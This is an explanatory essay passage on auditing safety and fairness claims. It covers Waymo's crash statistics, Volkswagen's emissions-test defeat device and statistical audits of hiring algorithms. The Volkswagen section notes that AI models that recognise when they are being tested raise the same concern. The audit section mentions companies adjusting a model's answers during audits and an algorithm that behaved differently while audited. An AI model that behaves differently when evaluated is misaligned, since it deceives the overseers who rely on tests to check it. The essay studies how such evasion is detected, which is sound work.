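### How a fleet average hides a fault

These incidents had no effect on Waymo's safety comparison, because it counts crashes and none of the incidents involved one. Even if passing a bus sometimes led to a crash, the fault might not show up in the average.

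The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet drives 100 million miles and meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles. Human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in 5,000. Because of a fault, the fleet's cars pass one in 500. One illegal pass in 200 seriously injures a child. In all other situations, the cars are about 20 times safer than human drivers.

| Over 100 million miles | Human drivers | Cars with the fault |
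|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses met | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Illegal passes | 10 | 100 |
| Serious crashes expected at buses | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Serious crashes expected elsewhere | 19.95 | 1 |
| All serious crashes expected | 20 | 1.5 |

Around school buses, these cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers. Across all their miles, their expected number of serious crashes is still 92.5% lower than for human drivers, compared with about 95% lower if they were as safe as human drivers around school buses. There is a 61% chance (e^-0.5) that the fault injures no child in the 100 million miles and so does not appear in the crash figures. Parents at the bus stop could reasonably object to the cars even though the average would be correct.

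An auditor who suspects this fault can test for it much faster by counting buses instead of miles. By the rule of three, 15,000 encounters without an illegal pass would show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 5,000. In the example, the cars would drive 30 million miles to meet that many buses, which would take less than eight weeks of school at Waymo's current pace. The cameras on Austin's buses were a severe test of this kind because they recorded the one situation in which the fault appeared.

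Waymo is confident that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its chief safety officer, who said that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. These totals don't show whether he is right, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter for both. Waymo could presumably publish its own rate, since it knows that its cars handle thousands of encounters a week.

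### Old miles, new software and new cities

The recall covered software that Waymo released from August 20, 2025 until just before the release of November 5, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. By the end of June 2025 Waymo had already driven 96 million miles. If the fault arrived with the August release, none of those miles could have revealed it. (The fault may be older, since Atlanta's count of violations starts in May.)

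Waymo's safety page combines miles from all its software versions. The company argues that dividing the miles would leave too few for each version, and that researchers also combine different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. It adds that most of the miles are recent because the service has grown quickly. About 65% of the 271.3 million miles date from the year after June 2025. Waymo relies on a separate internal process of tests and reviews to support the narrower claim that a new version is safe to release.

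This division is reasonable, but the published record is then much weaker evidence about next month's software than about the service's past performance. An auditor could use conservative Bayesian inference, with the old miles as a prior for a new version, if there were good reason to believe that the update had not made the car worse. The school-bus case shows why that belief needs its own evidence.

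Waymo's best evidence is that its results have held steady while its cars, software and territory changed. In June 2026 it pointed out that its safety figures had stayed strong as it extended its service to airports and a larger part of the San Francisco Bay Area. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 96 million miles, and 82% after 170 million, 220.6 million and 271.3 million.

Those totals overlap, so some of the stability is automatic. A fairer check uses only the newest miles. Subtracting the March 2026 totals from the June ones leaves about 51 million miles, with roughly 160 injury crashes expected and 27 observed, a reduction of about 83%. This assumes that Waymo did not revise the older counts in between. The improvement over human drivers therefore seems to carry over from one period to the next, at least on average.

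Waymo's rate of injury crashes also seems to carry over between cities. It ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. An auditor might therefore predict results in another large, warm American city better from Waymo's crash rate than from its 82% reduction relative to human drivers, which depends on how often people crash there.

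A new city's own record is at first weak evidence about the rarest crashes. In Atlanta, where the television station filmed the school bus, Waymo drove its first 5.4 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. The evidence is good for more common crashes, because the Atlanta figures for airbag and injury crashes were statistically significant.

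Two later recalls involve situations that are rare or missing in Waymo's safety comparison. In May 2026 Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software might let a car "enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving at speed" (NHTSA, 2026). The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so its 95% figure is not evidence about such a fault.

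Waymo notes that the cities in its data also have no appreciable snowfall. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon start driving without a human behind the wheel in four more cities, including Denver, where it snows regularly.

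## Volkswagen's diesel engines in the laboratory and on the road

Waymo's crash record comes from whatever traffic its taxis meet, whereas American regulators have checked new cars' exhaust mainly with a laboratory test in which every car drives the same published pattern. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from model year 2009 that met the limits in the laboratory but in normal driving emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that help to form smog.

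### What the laboratory test measured

In the test, a driver runs the car on rollers through a prescribed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American sequence, called FTP-75, covers 17.8 kilometres in 31 minutes, at an average of 34 km/h and a maximum of 91 km/h. It starts with a cold engine, pauses for ten minutes, then repeats its opening part with the engine warm. The laboratory is at 20 to 30°C. For the cars in this case, the limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and it applied for ten years or 120,000 miles. Two supplementary sequences cover fast, aggressive driving and the use of air conditioning in hot weather.

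Regulators took a pass in the laboratory to mean that the car would be about as clean on the road. This inference relied on the assumption that emissions depend on driving style and conditions, so that similar driving produces similar exhaust anywhere. The assumption was plausible, partly because engineers had based the test's driving sequence on a real route through Los Angeles. But American rules did not require anyone to check passenger cars on the road, though they did require such checks for heavy-duty engines.

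### Three cars on five routes

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars exceeded European emissions limits on the road by an average of four to seven times. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then paid a team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars in the United States, where the limits were stricter. The team reported its results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

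The team tested three cars, labelled A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two with high emissions, A and B, were Volkswagens. Both had the same 2.0-litre engine but cleaned the exhaust differently. Car A stored nitrogen oxides in a trap and periodically broke them down, while Car B injected a urea solution. Car C was heavier, with a 3.0-litre engine and a urea system.

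Each car carried portable instruments that sampled its exhaust as it drove. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions, calculated from the team's readings, as multiples of the American limit.

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles area | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City streets, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road to Mount Baldy | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
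| City streets, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| City streets, San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The Los Angeles city route gives the most useful comparison because it follows essentially the same streets as the route on which the laboratory sequence is based. Car A emitted about 45 times as much per kilometre on those streets as it did in the laboratory, and Car B about 50 times as much.

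Car C stayed close to the limit except on the mountain road, which climbs about 1,000 metres. The car's results show that a diesel could come near the American limit in ordinary city and highway driving, and that a car can be fairly clean on most routes and still emit far too much on one.

The team also drove Car B nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but they fell below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. An auditor who measured only those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

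Thompson and colleagues cautioned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesel cars in general.

### Which assumption was wrong?

A laboratory pass predicts low emissions on the road only if we also assume that the portable instruments read correctly, the car is in working order, and nothing about the road makes the exhaust much harder to clean. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that when a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed".

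The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which quotes him, gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed there was another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. The same response was right in one case and wrong in the other, and astronomers needed further observations to find out which.

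With the cars, too, there were several things to blame, and the team's own measurements already counted against many of them.

- **The instruments.** On the laboratory sequence, the portable instruments gave a figure for Car B about a fifth lower than the laboratory's own. An error of that size can't explain a reading of 19 times the limit.
- **Driving style.** Two drivers took turns on repeated routes. The aggressive laboratory sequence reaches 129 km/h and, by a common measure, involves twice as much acceleration as the highway route. Car B's emissions in that sequence were about 97% below the limit, except when its soot filter was cleaning itself.
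- **A cold engine.** The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the results better than in the laboratory.
- **The soot filter.** The filter's self-cleaning raised Car A's emissions by 19% to 97% on the routes where it happened. On the same routes without it, they were still at least nine times the limit.
- **A broken car.** The cars' computers reported no faults, and Cars A and B passed in the laboratory.

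Hills and exhaust system design were harder to rule out as explanations. The researchers suggested that Cars B and C differed because Car B's catalyst might be too small, because the car might be conserving urea, or because the two cars controlled their exhaust systems differently. The last suggestion was close to the truth, but the researchers did not suggest that the controls might work differently during a test. They took the laboratory passes as further confirmation that Cars A and B "were operating as intended and did not have any malfunctions". The cars were operating as Volkswagen intended, which included controlling emissions differently during a test.

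### From the road study to the admission

The study led EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. According to EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen attributed the high emissions over the following year to various technical issues and unexpected conditions of use. In December 2014 it recalled cars to correct the problem. CARB tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement. It then widened its tests, and none of the technical causes Volkswagen had suggested could explain the results.

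The recall was a useful experiment because if a technical defect had caused the gap, repairing it should have closed most of the gap. But by Duhem's argument, Volkswagen could always have proposed another defect. Regulators ended the search by refusing to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen admitted the real cause to them (CARB, 2015). Software in the cars detected when an emissions test was under way and turned the emission controls fully on only then.

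EPA announced on September 25 that it would now screen for such software as part of its checks, according to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*. CARB tested two models with larger engines, a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg, using what it called "non-traditional" test sequences. It found the same kind of behaviour that Volkswagen had already admitted to in other cars. Volkswagen and Audi then told the regulators that the issues extended to all their 3.0-litre diesel engines from model years 2009 to 2016, according to CARB.

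Changing the driving sequence in the laboratory separates the explanations better than another road test. The rollers, instruments and air temperature can stay the same while only the sequence changes. If emissions then rise sharply, hills, traffic, weather and portable equipment cannot be the reason. A harder sequence could still be the cause, so the strongest version of the test uses an unfamiliar sequence no more demanding than the official one.

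The official test was still of some use here, because the Touareg failed it too. A pass also shows that a car's equipment can clean the exhaust to the required standard under test conditions. Cars A and B passed, which weakened the excuse that the technology was inadequate.

### An explanation the test was not designed to exclude

The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks that scientists often face a problem of unconceived alternatives. They accept the theory that best fits the evidence among those they have thought of, but the true theory may not be among them. His evidence is that the observations that supported Aristotle's mechanics in its day also supported Descartes's mechanics, which nobody had yet conceived, and that the same thing happened again with Newton and his successors. Stanford infers that there are probably theories nobody has thought of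 that fit today's evidence as well as the current ones do.

Philip Kitcher and others reply that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to give up a well-supported theory, and that critics should produce a rival before asking anyone to take it seriously. Stanford accepts that his historical argument is fallible, but he thinks the record gives a positive reason to expect rivals, even when nobody can name one.

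Volkswagen's software is only a loose example of Stanford's problem, because people had already conceived of such software. The Clean Air Act prohibited it, and it was known in law as a "defeat device". Someone could therefore have met Kitcher's demand for a specific rival before the road study. The approval test, however, was designed to exclude cars whose engines or exhaust systems were too dirty. It had almost no chance of excluding a car that was clean only during the test, so it was not a severe test of the claim that a car is clean in use.

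The hypothesis "clean on the official sequence, dirty elsewhere" has the same form as Goodman's "grue". In the loan audit, drawing the test cases at random protected against a program built to pass only the tests, but Volkswagen's engineers knew the driving sequence in advance because regulators had published it.

An auditor can therefore look for alternatives that nobody has listed by asking which systems would pass this particular test and still fail in use, as well as what could be wrong with the system. The answer will be incomplete, but for a fixed public test it should always include systems made to pass that test.

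### Predictable and unpredictable tests

Testing exposed the software, though the case is sometimes taken as a reason to distrust testing in general. The team drove Car A on four of the five test routes and Car B on all five, and each car's average emissions were at least eight times the limit on every route it drove. One drive along any of those routes would have revealed a problem that a thousand repetitions of the official sequence would have missed. The case therefore supports a narrower distrust of tests whose conditions the maker knows in advance and has a reason to exploit. The same concern applies to AI models that can recognise when someone is testing them.

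Making test conditions unpredictable does not make a rare fault easier to find. Suppose that Car C had emitted too much only on mountain roads, and that 2% of all trips included one. Fifty randomly chosen trips would have a 36% chance of including no mountain road, whether or not the maker knew the routes in advance.

Regulators can also repeat a fixed test, an advantage they would be unwise to give up. On the highway route, Car A emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on a 54-minute run in light traffic and 0.81 on the return run in the rush hour, which took 1 hour 41 minutes. Its soot filter was also cleaning itself during the second run, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the traffic. A car whose true emissions are near the limit might pass a road test one day and fail it the next. Comparing two manufacturers' cars is also easier if both have driven the same sequence.

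A regulator can keep the fixed test and add one with varying conditions. The European Commission had a working group on this before the scandal. Thompson and colleagues describe its two most promising options as randomly generated driving sequences in the laboratory and road tests with portable instruments. Random sequences keep the measurements precise and make the test hard to predict. But they still take place in a laboratory, so they cannot rule out that a car behaves differently on the road.

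Members of the working group already had plenty of evidence that a road test was needed. ICCT (2014) assembled measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, and all but one of the organisations that supplied the European data were stakeholders in the group.

Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. The road test takes 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with roughly equal shares of town, country and motorway driving. The rules set ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude, but traffic, weather and route vary from trip to trip. The test therefore covers a range of conditions, but those conditions are not a random sample of all driving.

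The European laboratory limit for diesel cars is 0.08 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The rules let a car exceed this limit by a stated factor to allow for measurement error on the road.

| Stage of the European rules | Permitted multiple | Grams per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 2.1 | 0.168 |
| From 2020 | 1.43 | 0.114 |
| From 2023 | 1.1 | 0.088 |

Each stage applied to new models first and to other new cars later. The reductions matter because a car can emit up to the permitted multiple on every trip and still pass, even if the instruments' error is smaller than that margin. Even the loosest margin would have been tight enough to catch Volkswagen's software. On the five American test routes, the lowest average for either Volkswagen was 0.344 grams per kilometre, about twice what Europe allowed in 2017. On the long drive to Seattle and back, Car B averaged 0.26 grams per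 kilometre, which was also above that limit.

Car C's high emissions would have been harder to detect. It emitted 0.409 grams per kilometre on the road to Mount Baldy, but less than 0.08 on every other route. The European rules limit the total climb on a test trip to 1,200 metres per 100 kilometres. The Mount Baldy route climbs about 1,700, so a regulator who followed those rules could not have used it for an approval test.

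## Auditing a hiring algorithm for discrimination

An audit for discrimination compares how a program treats different groups of people, whereas an emissions test compares each car with a fixed limit. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires such audits for automated tools that employers use in hiring. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an independent auditor must test the tool before its first use and once a year after that, to see whether it disadvantages people of any race, ethnicity or sex. A summary must be public, and fines go up to $1,500 per instance. Cen and Alur class the auditor as external, meaning independent of the audited organisation but hired by it.

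The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, every group's ratio should be at least 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

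### What 400 applicants can show

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 applicants from group A (40%) and 60 of 200 from group B (30%). The impact ratio for group B is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

If these 400 people are everyone who applied last year, last year's ratio was exactly 0.75 and there is nothing to estimate. Uncertainty comes in when the auditor wants to say something about future applicants. The bridging assumption is that the 400 are like a random sample of the people who will apply. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard error of about

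√(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/80 − 1/200) ≈ 0.138

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.98. A ratio of 1 is just outside the interval, so there is some evidence that the tool selects the two groups at different rates. But 0.8 is well inside it, so the data do not show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. If the observed rates stayed at 40% and 30%, the auditor would need about 3,500 applicants in each group for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

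Most research on this problem measures the gap between the two selection rates, here ten percentage points, rather than their ratio. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, suggest that a small gap may be thought of as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, but whether it is stronger depends on how selective the tool is. A gap of at most five points guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 only if the tool selects at least 25% of the favoured group. If it selects 4% of one group and 2% of the other, the gap is two points, but the ratio is 0.5.

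### Subgroups with nobody in them

A tool can treat women and older applicants fairly on average and still treat older women badly. To check for this, the auditor might record ten yes/no attributes for each applicant, which define 2^10 = 1,024 subgroups. If 400 applicants fall into these at random, with every subgroup equally likely, about 693 subgroups will be empty, 271 will have one person and only 60 will have two or more. Real applicants are less evenly spread, so even more subgroups would be empty. In a subgroup of one, the selection rate can only be 0% or 100%. Putting 200 people in every subgroup would take at least 204,800 applicants.

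Small groups also cause false alarms. Suppose the tool selects 40% of every group in the long run, and the auditor compares ten groups of 20 applicants. By chance alone, the highest rate will typically be about 57% and the lowest about 23%, for an impact ratio of about 0.4. Larger groups reduce this problem, but an auditor who separately tests 1,024 subgroups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, should still expect about 51 from a tool that treats all subgroups alike.

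An auditor who can query the tool can fill the empty subgroups with invented applicants instead of waiting for real ones. If the ten attributes were the tool's only inputs, and it had no memory or randomness, 1,024 queries would show everything it does. But a tool that reads whole résumés has a vast number of possible inputs in each subgroup.

Invented applications are most useful in pairs. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* compares black-box audits to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names. The same method can show that a hiring tool reacts to names, but it can't establish the impact ratio, because a tool that ignores names may still select fewer people from one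 group based on their schools, addresses or gaps in employment. To measure the ratio, the auditor needs applications that resemble the ones the tool will receive.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the law presumes that the tool complies, somebody has to prove a violation, but if it presumes a violation, the company has to prove compliance.

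In the example, the question is whether group B's selection rate is at least 80% of group A's. Suppose the tool again selects 80 of 200 applicants from group A, and the side with the burden of proof is allowed a 5% risk of error. For a wide range of group B results, the verdict then depends on which side has that burden.

| Selected from group B, out of 200 | Verdict if the law presumes compliance | Verdict if the law presumes a violation |
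|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | Violation | Violation |
| 51 to 78 | Compliant | Violation |
| 79 or more | Compliant | Compliant |

The observed result, 60, is in the middle row, so "the audit found no violation" and "the audit failed to show compliance" would both be accurate.

A presumption of compliance makes a small audit easy to pass. If the tool's true selection rates are 40% and 30%, an audit with 200 applicants in each group has only about a 12% chance of reporting a violation of the four-fifths rule, so passing it is not a severe test. Cen and Alur point out that this presumption also gives the company no incentive to hand over evidence, whereas a presumption of noncompliance does. They leave the choice to lawmakers, who may want to shift the burden of proof if auditors cannot realistically meet it. When data are this scarce, the choice of presumption seems to matter more than any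 refinement of the statistics.

### Choosing the applications to send

When an auditor draws applications at random, the number of queries needed to estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. If the rates are 40% and 30%, estimating the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,400 queries, and to within one point about 35,000.

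Yan and Zhang asked whether an auditor could do better by choosing each query based on earlier answers. They assume the auditor knows the applicant population and the class of models the tool belongs to, such as all formulas that add up points and select everyone above a cutoff. Their basic procedure repeats three steps.

1. Keep every model in the class that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. Find the largest and smallest gap in selection rates among these models. If the two differ by no more than 2ε, stop and report the midpoint, which is then within ε of the truth.
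3. Otherwise, send the application that will leave the least work to do in the worst case, and discard the models that the answer contradicts.

Suppose the auditor knows that the tool scores each application from 1 to 128 by a published formula and selects everyone at or above a secret cutoff. There are 128 possible cutoffs. If the tool selects an application with a score of 64, the cutoff is 64 or lower, which rules out half the possibilities. Seven such queries identify the cutoff. The auditor can then calculate the selection rate of any group whose scores are known, however small the group is. The auditor can stop earlier if all the remaining cutoffs would give nearly the same gap in selection rates between groups.

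These conclusions hold only if the tool's rule belongs to the assumed class. If the tool also rejects everyone from one district, the seven answers may still fit a cutoff perfectly, in which case the auditor will report a precise but wrong figure.

Yan and Zhang prove that their procedure needs as few queries in the worst case as any method without randomness. But finding the best next query is computationally intractable, so they also give a faster approximation. They tested the approximation on two small problems, predicting reoffending and predicting students' results, using 20 to 120 queries. For every number of queries tested, it left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling did. One of the two query-choosing methods they tried generally gave estimates with a lower average error than random sampling, but it was not always the same method.

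They also found that for point formulas, under some assumptions about the applicants, the number of queries grows roughly with the number of features in the formula or with 1/ε², whichever is smaller. For a class flexible enough to fit about 1/ε² cases in every possible way, random sampling is close to the best anyone can do in the hardest situations.

Later work relaxes the assumption of a known class. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2025) presents a method that does not need it, but the number of samples needed to estimate a gap between groups still grows with 1/ε². *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends the theory from two groups to any number and answers a question Yan and Zhang left open. Its method learns how the tool's answers compare between groups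 without reconstructing the tool. It also identifies the kinds of applicant for whom the disparity is largest, which an auditor of the 1,024 subgroups would want to know. The method's guarantees still depend on how complicated these comparisons between groups can be.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The auditor trains two smaller stand-in models that roughly reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest disparity it can find and the other with the smallest. It then queries the real model on the texts where the two disagree most, and repeats the process. The table compares this method with random sampling that draws a set share from each group.

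| Task | Acceptable error | Queries, chosen | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Detecting hateful comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Guessing professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Guessing professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a model that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. Savings were smaller on the biographies, which are closer to hiring and were used to audit a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The counts also record when the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, which the researchers could see because they knew the right answer. A real auditor would have to judge from the distance between the stand-ins, which is reliable only if models of that kind can imitate the audited one.

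Hartmann and colleagues measured how well the model ranks people who belong in a category above people who do not, and compared the results between groups. They did not measure selection rates. A hiring tool could rank people equally well in both groups and still select far fewer people from one of them, so their method does not yet provide an impact ratio.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

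An auditor can also save queries by drawing applications at random and stopping early, using a sequential test whose stopping rule accounts for repeated looks at the data. Recalculating a 95% interval after every answer and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely, because each look is another chance for one.

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) allow two groups' selection rates to differ by up to five percentage points. After each answer, their auditor finds the pair of rates within this limit that best fits the data, and the best-fitting pair over the limit. It reports a violation if the pair over the limit makes the data at least 16 times as probable as the pair within it does. It reports compliance if the pair within the limit makes the data about 4.75 times as probable as the pair over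 it does. Otherwise the audit continues, up to a maximum of 4,000 queries.

For the 400 applicants in the example, the pair that violates the limit makes the data only about 1.7 times as probable, so the auditor would continue. If the observed rates stayed the same, this ratio would reach 16 at about 1,000 applicants per group.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the method on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using two sets of American census data. They compared men and women and ran each audit 20 times. All four models in the table exceeded the limit.

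| True gap (points) | Average queries before stopping | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with all 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| 17.1 | 215 | 100% | 100% |
| 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| 8.9 | 2,412 | 70% | 95% |

The test detected large gaps quickly. For smaller gaps, it used about 40% fewer queries but reached fewer correct verdicts. No audit in the table wrongly cleared a model, and every run that didn't reach a correct verdict was inconclusive. An inconclusive result is better than a wrong verdict, though a law that presumes compliance might treat them the same way.

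The researchers also ran audits that compared only the people who actually earned more than $50,000, which in hiring would mean comparing only the qualified applicants. With true gaps of about eight points, 70% to 80% of these audits were inconclusive. In hiring, it is also hard to find out who was qualified, because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their thresholds from a simpler kind of test and do not claim that the thresholds guarantee a particular error rate. An official audit would need that guarantee, or at least a trial of the procedure on many tools with known gaps.

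### When the company may adjust its answers

The results so far assume that the tool gives the auditor the same answers it would give anyone else. Yan and Zhang also studied guarantees that hold even if the company adjusts its answers, and showed that these can require far more queries than an ordinary estimate. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, found that choosing queries cleverly loses its advantage for high-capacity models when the company can adjust the answers.

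A model's capacity is, roughly, its ability to fit any set of answers, including random ones. A formula with three weights has little capacity, and a large neural network has a lot. Godinot and colleagues prove that if a model can fit every possible pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The guarantee depends on how many applications from each group the auditor tests, but not on which ones, because the auditor can't infer the model's answer for one applicant from its answer for another, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. They prove a similar result for models that can fit many, but not all, patterns. In their experiments on three data sets, the guarantees grew weaker as capacity increased.

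These results are consistent with the savings that Hartmann and colleagues report for language models, because the models in those experiments did not adjust their answers. Random sampling gives as good a guarantee as any other method, but for a high-capacity model even the best guarantee may be too weak to use. A city that expected companies to adjust their answers would have reason to prefer simple hiring tools, or to ask for more than black-box access, as Godinot and colleagues hope regulators will.

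In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose that auditors use their prior knowledge of the task, meaning the range of models they could reasonably expect to see, not a set of probabilities. The auditor collects cases with known right answers from an independent source and checks whether the tool's answers are plausible given those cases. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this check offers no protection if the company has the same knowledge, so the auditor must keep the data private. The auditor then has some chance of detecting adjusted answers, and can estimate that chance in advance under certain assumptions.

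The approach suits tasks with clear right answers, and hiring has fewer of these. An auditor could use past employees' performance reviews, but those cover only people who were hired, and the reviewers may have had the biases that the audit is meant to detect.

### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cen and Alur count five limitations in that argument, and these look quite different when applied to the hiring tool.

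One objection is that queries make it hard to understand a system as a whole. The nearly empty subgroups are an example, since nobody can learn from 400 answers how a tool treats 1,024 kinds of people. But the impact ratio is an average over applicants, which an auditor can estimate by random sampling without understanding the whole tool. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim "this tool does not discriminate" than against the claim "the ratio for women is at least 0.8".

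Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor cannot study a system's components separately. Cen and Alur describe a hiring system that sorts applicants into job categories, scores them with a different algorithm for each category, and then applies a cutoff. A ratio of 0.75 does not show which stage caused the disparity. This matters little for detecting a disparity, because applicants are affected in the same way whichever stage is responsible, but it matters a great deal for correcting one. The objection is therefore closely related to another of the five limitations, that black-box audits cannot suggest remedies. An employer can stop using a tool without knowing what is wrong with it, but the developer has to look inside to repair it.

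A further worry is that simple black-box audits can mislead. Suppose the tool fills two kinds of job:

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Engineering | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Both | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

The overall impact ratio is 1, but it is 0.5 for group B in engineering and 0.4 for group A in sales. An audit that reported only the overall ratio would be badly misleading. But an auditor can calculate the ratio for each department without access to the code, so this is an objection to careless audits more than to black-box ones.

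Some methods try to explain a tool's decisions from its answers alone, for example by changing one entry at a time. Such a method could miss a rule that penalises a career break only when it appears with a particular kind of degree. An auditor with white-box access could read that rule directly if the tool uses a simple points formula. A large neural network may contain no such rule to read, and the techniques for interpreting its internal activity need test data of their own.

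Cen and Alur hold that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum, though it is not always sufficient. They call it the most flexible and least ambiguous kind of access. For the hiring tool, this is convincing when the alternative is to inspect the training data or the training procedure. Two tools trained on the same records could have impact ratios of 0.75 and 0.95, and an auditor could tell which was which only from the tools' answers. An auditor can also use the same test on every vendor's tool, try hypothetical applicants, and run the audit before the employer starts using the tool.

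An auditor with white-box access to the finished tool can also send queries, however, so black-box access is no more flexible. The companion draft by Cen and Alur describes both as the most flexible option. The case for granting only black-box access therefore has to rest on cost and the protection of trade secrets. That protection is limited, since enough queries can reveal how a tool works. Cen and Alur suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate, but a low cap would make it harder to audit small subgroups. Ajarra and Basu try to ease this conflict with queries that reveal disparities between groups while making it computationally hard to work out the underlying model.

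Cen and Alur also claim in their draft that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, whereas human recruiters may act differently when they know an auditor is watching. That is true only if the auditor tests the same system that screens real applicants. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite critics of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm who found that the algorithm behaved differently during the audit than before it. White-box access would not solve this problem by itself, because auditors would still have to confirm that the code they inspect is the code used on real applicants.

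An auditor could also ask for an intermediate level of access, such as seeing the scores that many hiring tools calculate before they select or reject anyone. In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, access to the models' raw internal scores cut the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708 for the model with a 9.2-point gap. But when they compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000, the raw scores sometimes made the audit less conclusive. Comparing scores is also slightly different from comparing selection rates, because two groups can have the same average score but different selection rates if one group's scores cluster just below the cutoff.

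Cen and Alur recommend specifying the hypothesis test (the property, the presumption and the acceptable risk of error) before deciding how much access to grant. The evidence the test requires then determines the access. A few thousand genuine outputs from the tool would be enough for the overall impact ratio. An auditor who has to explain the disparity, or vouch for the tool's treatment of each of 1,024 subgroups, will need to see more of the tool, and a company that bears the burden of proof has a reason to provide that access.

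## Forecasting rare answers from a language model

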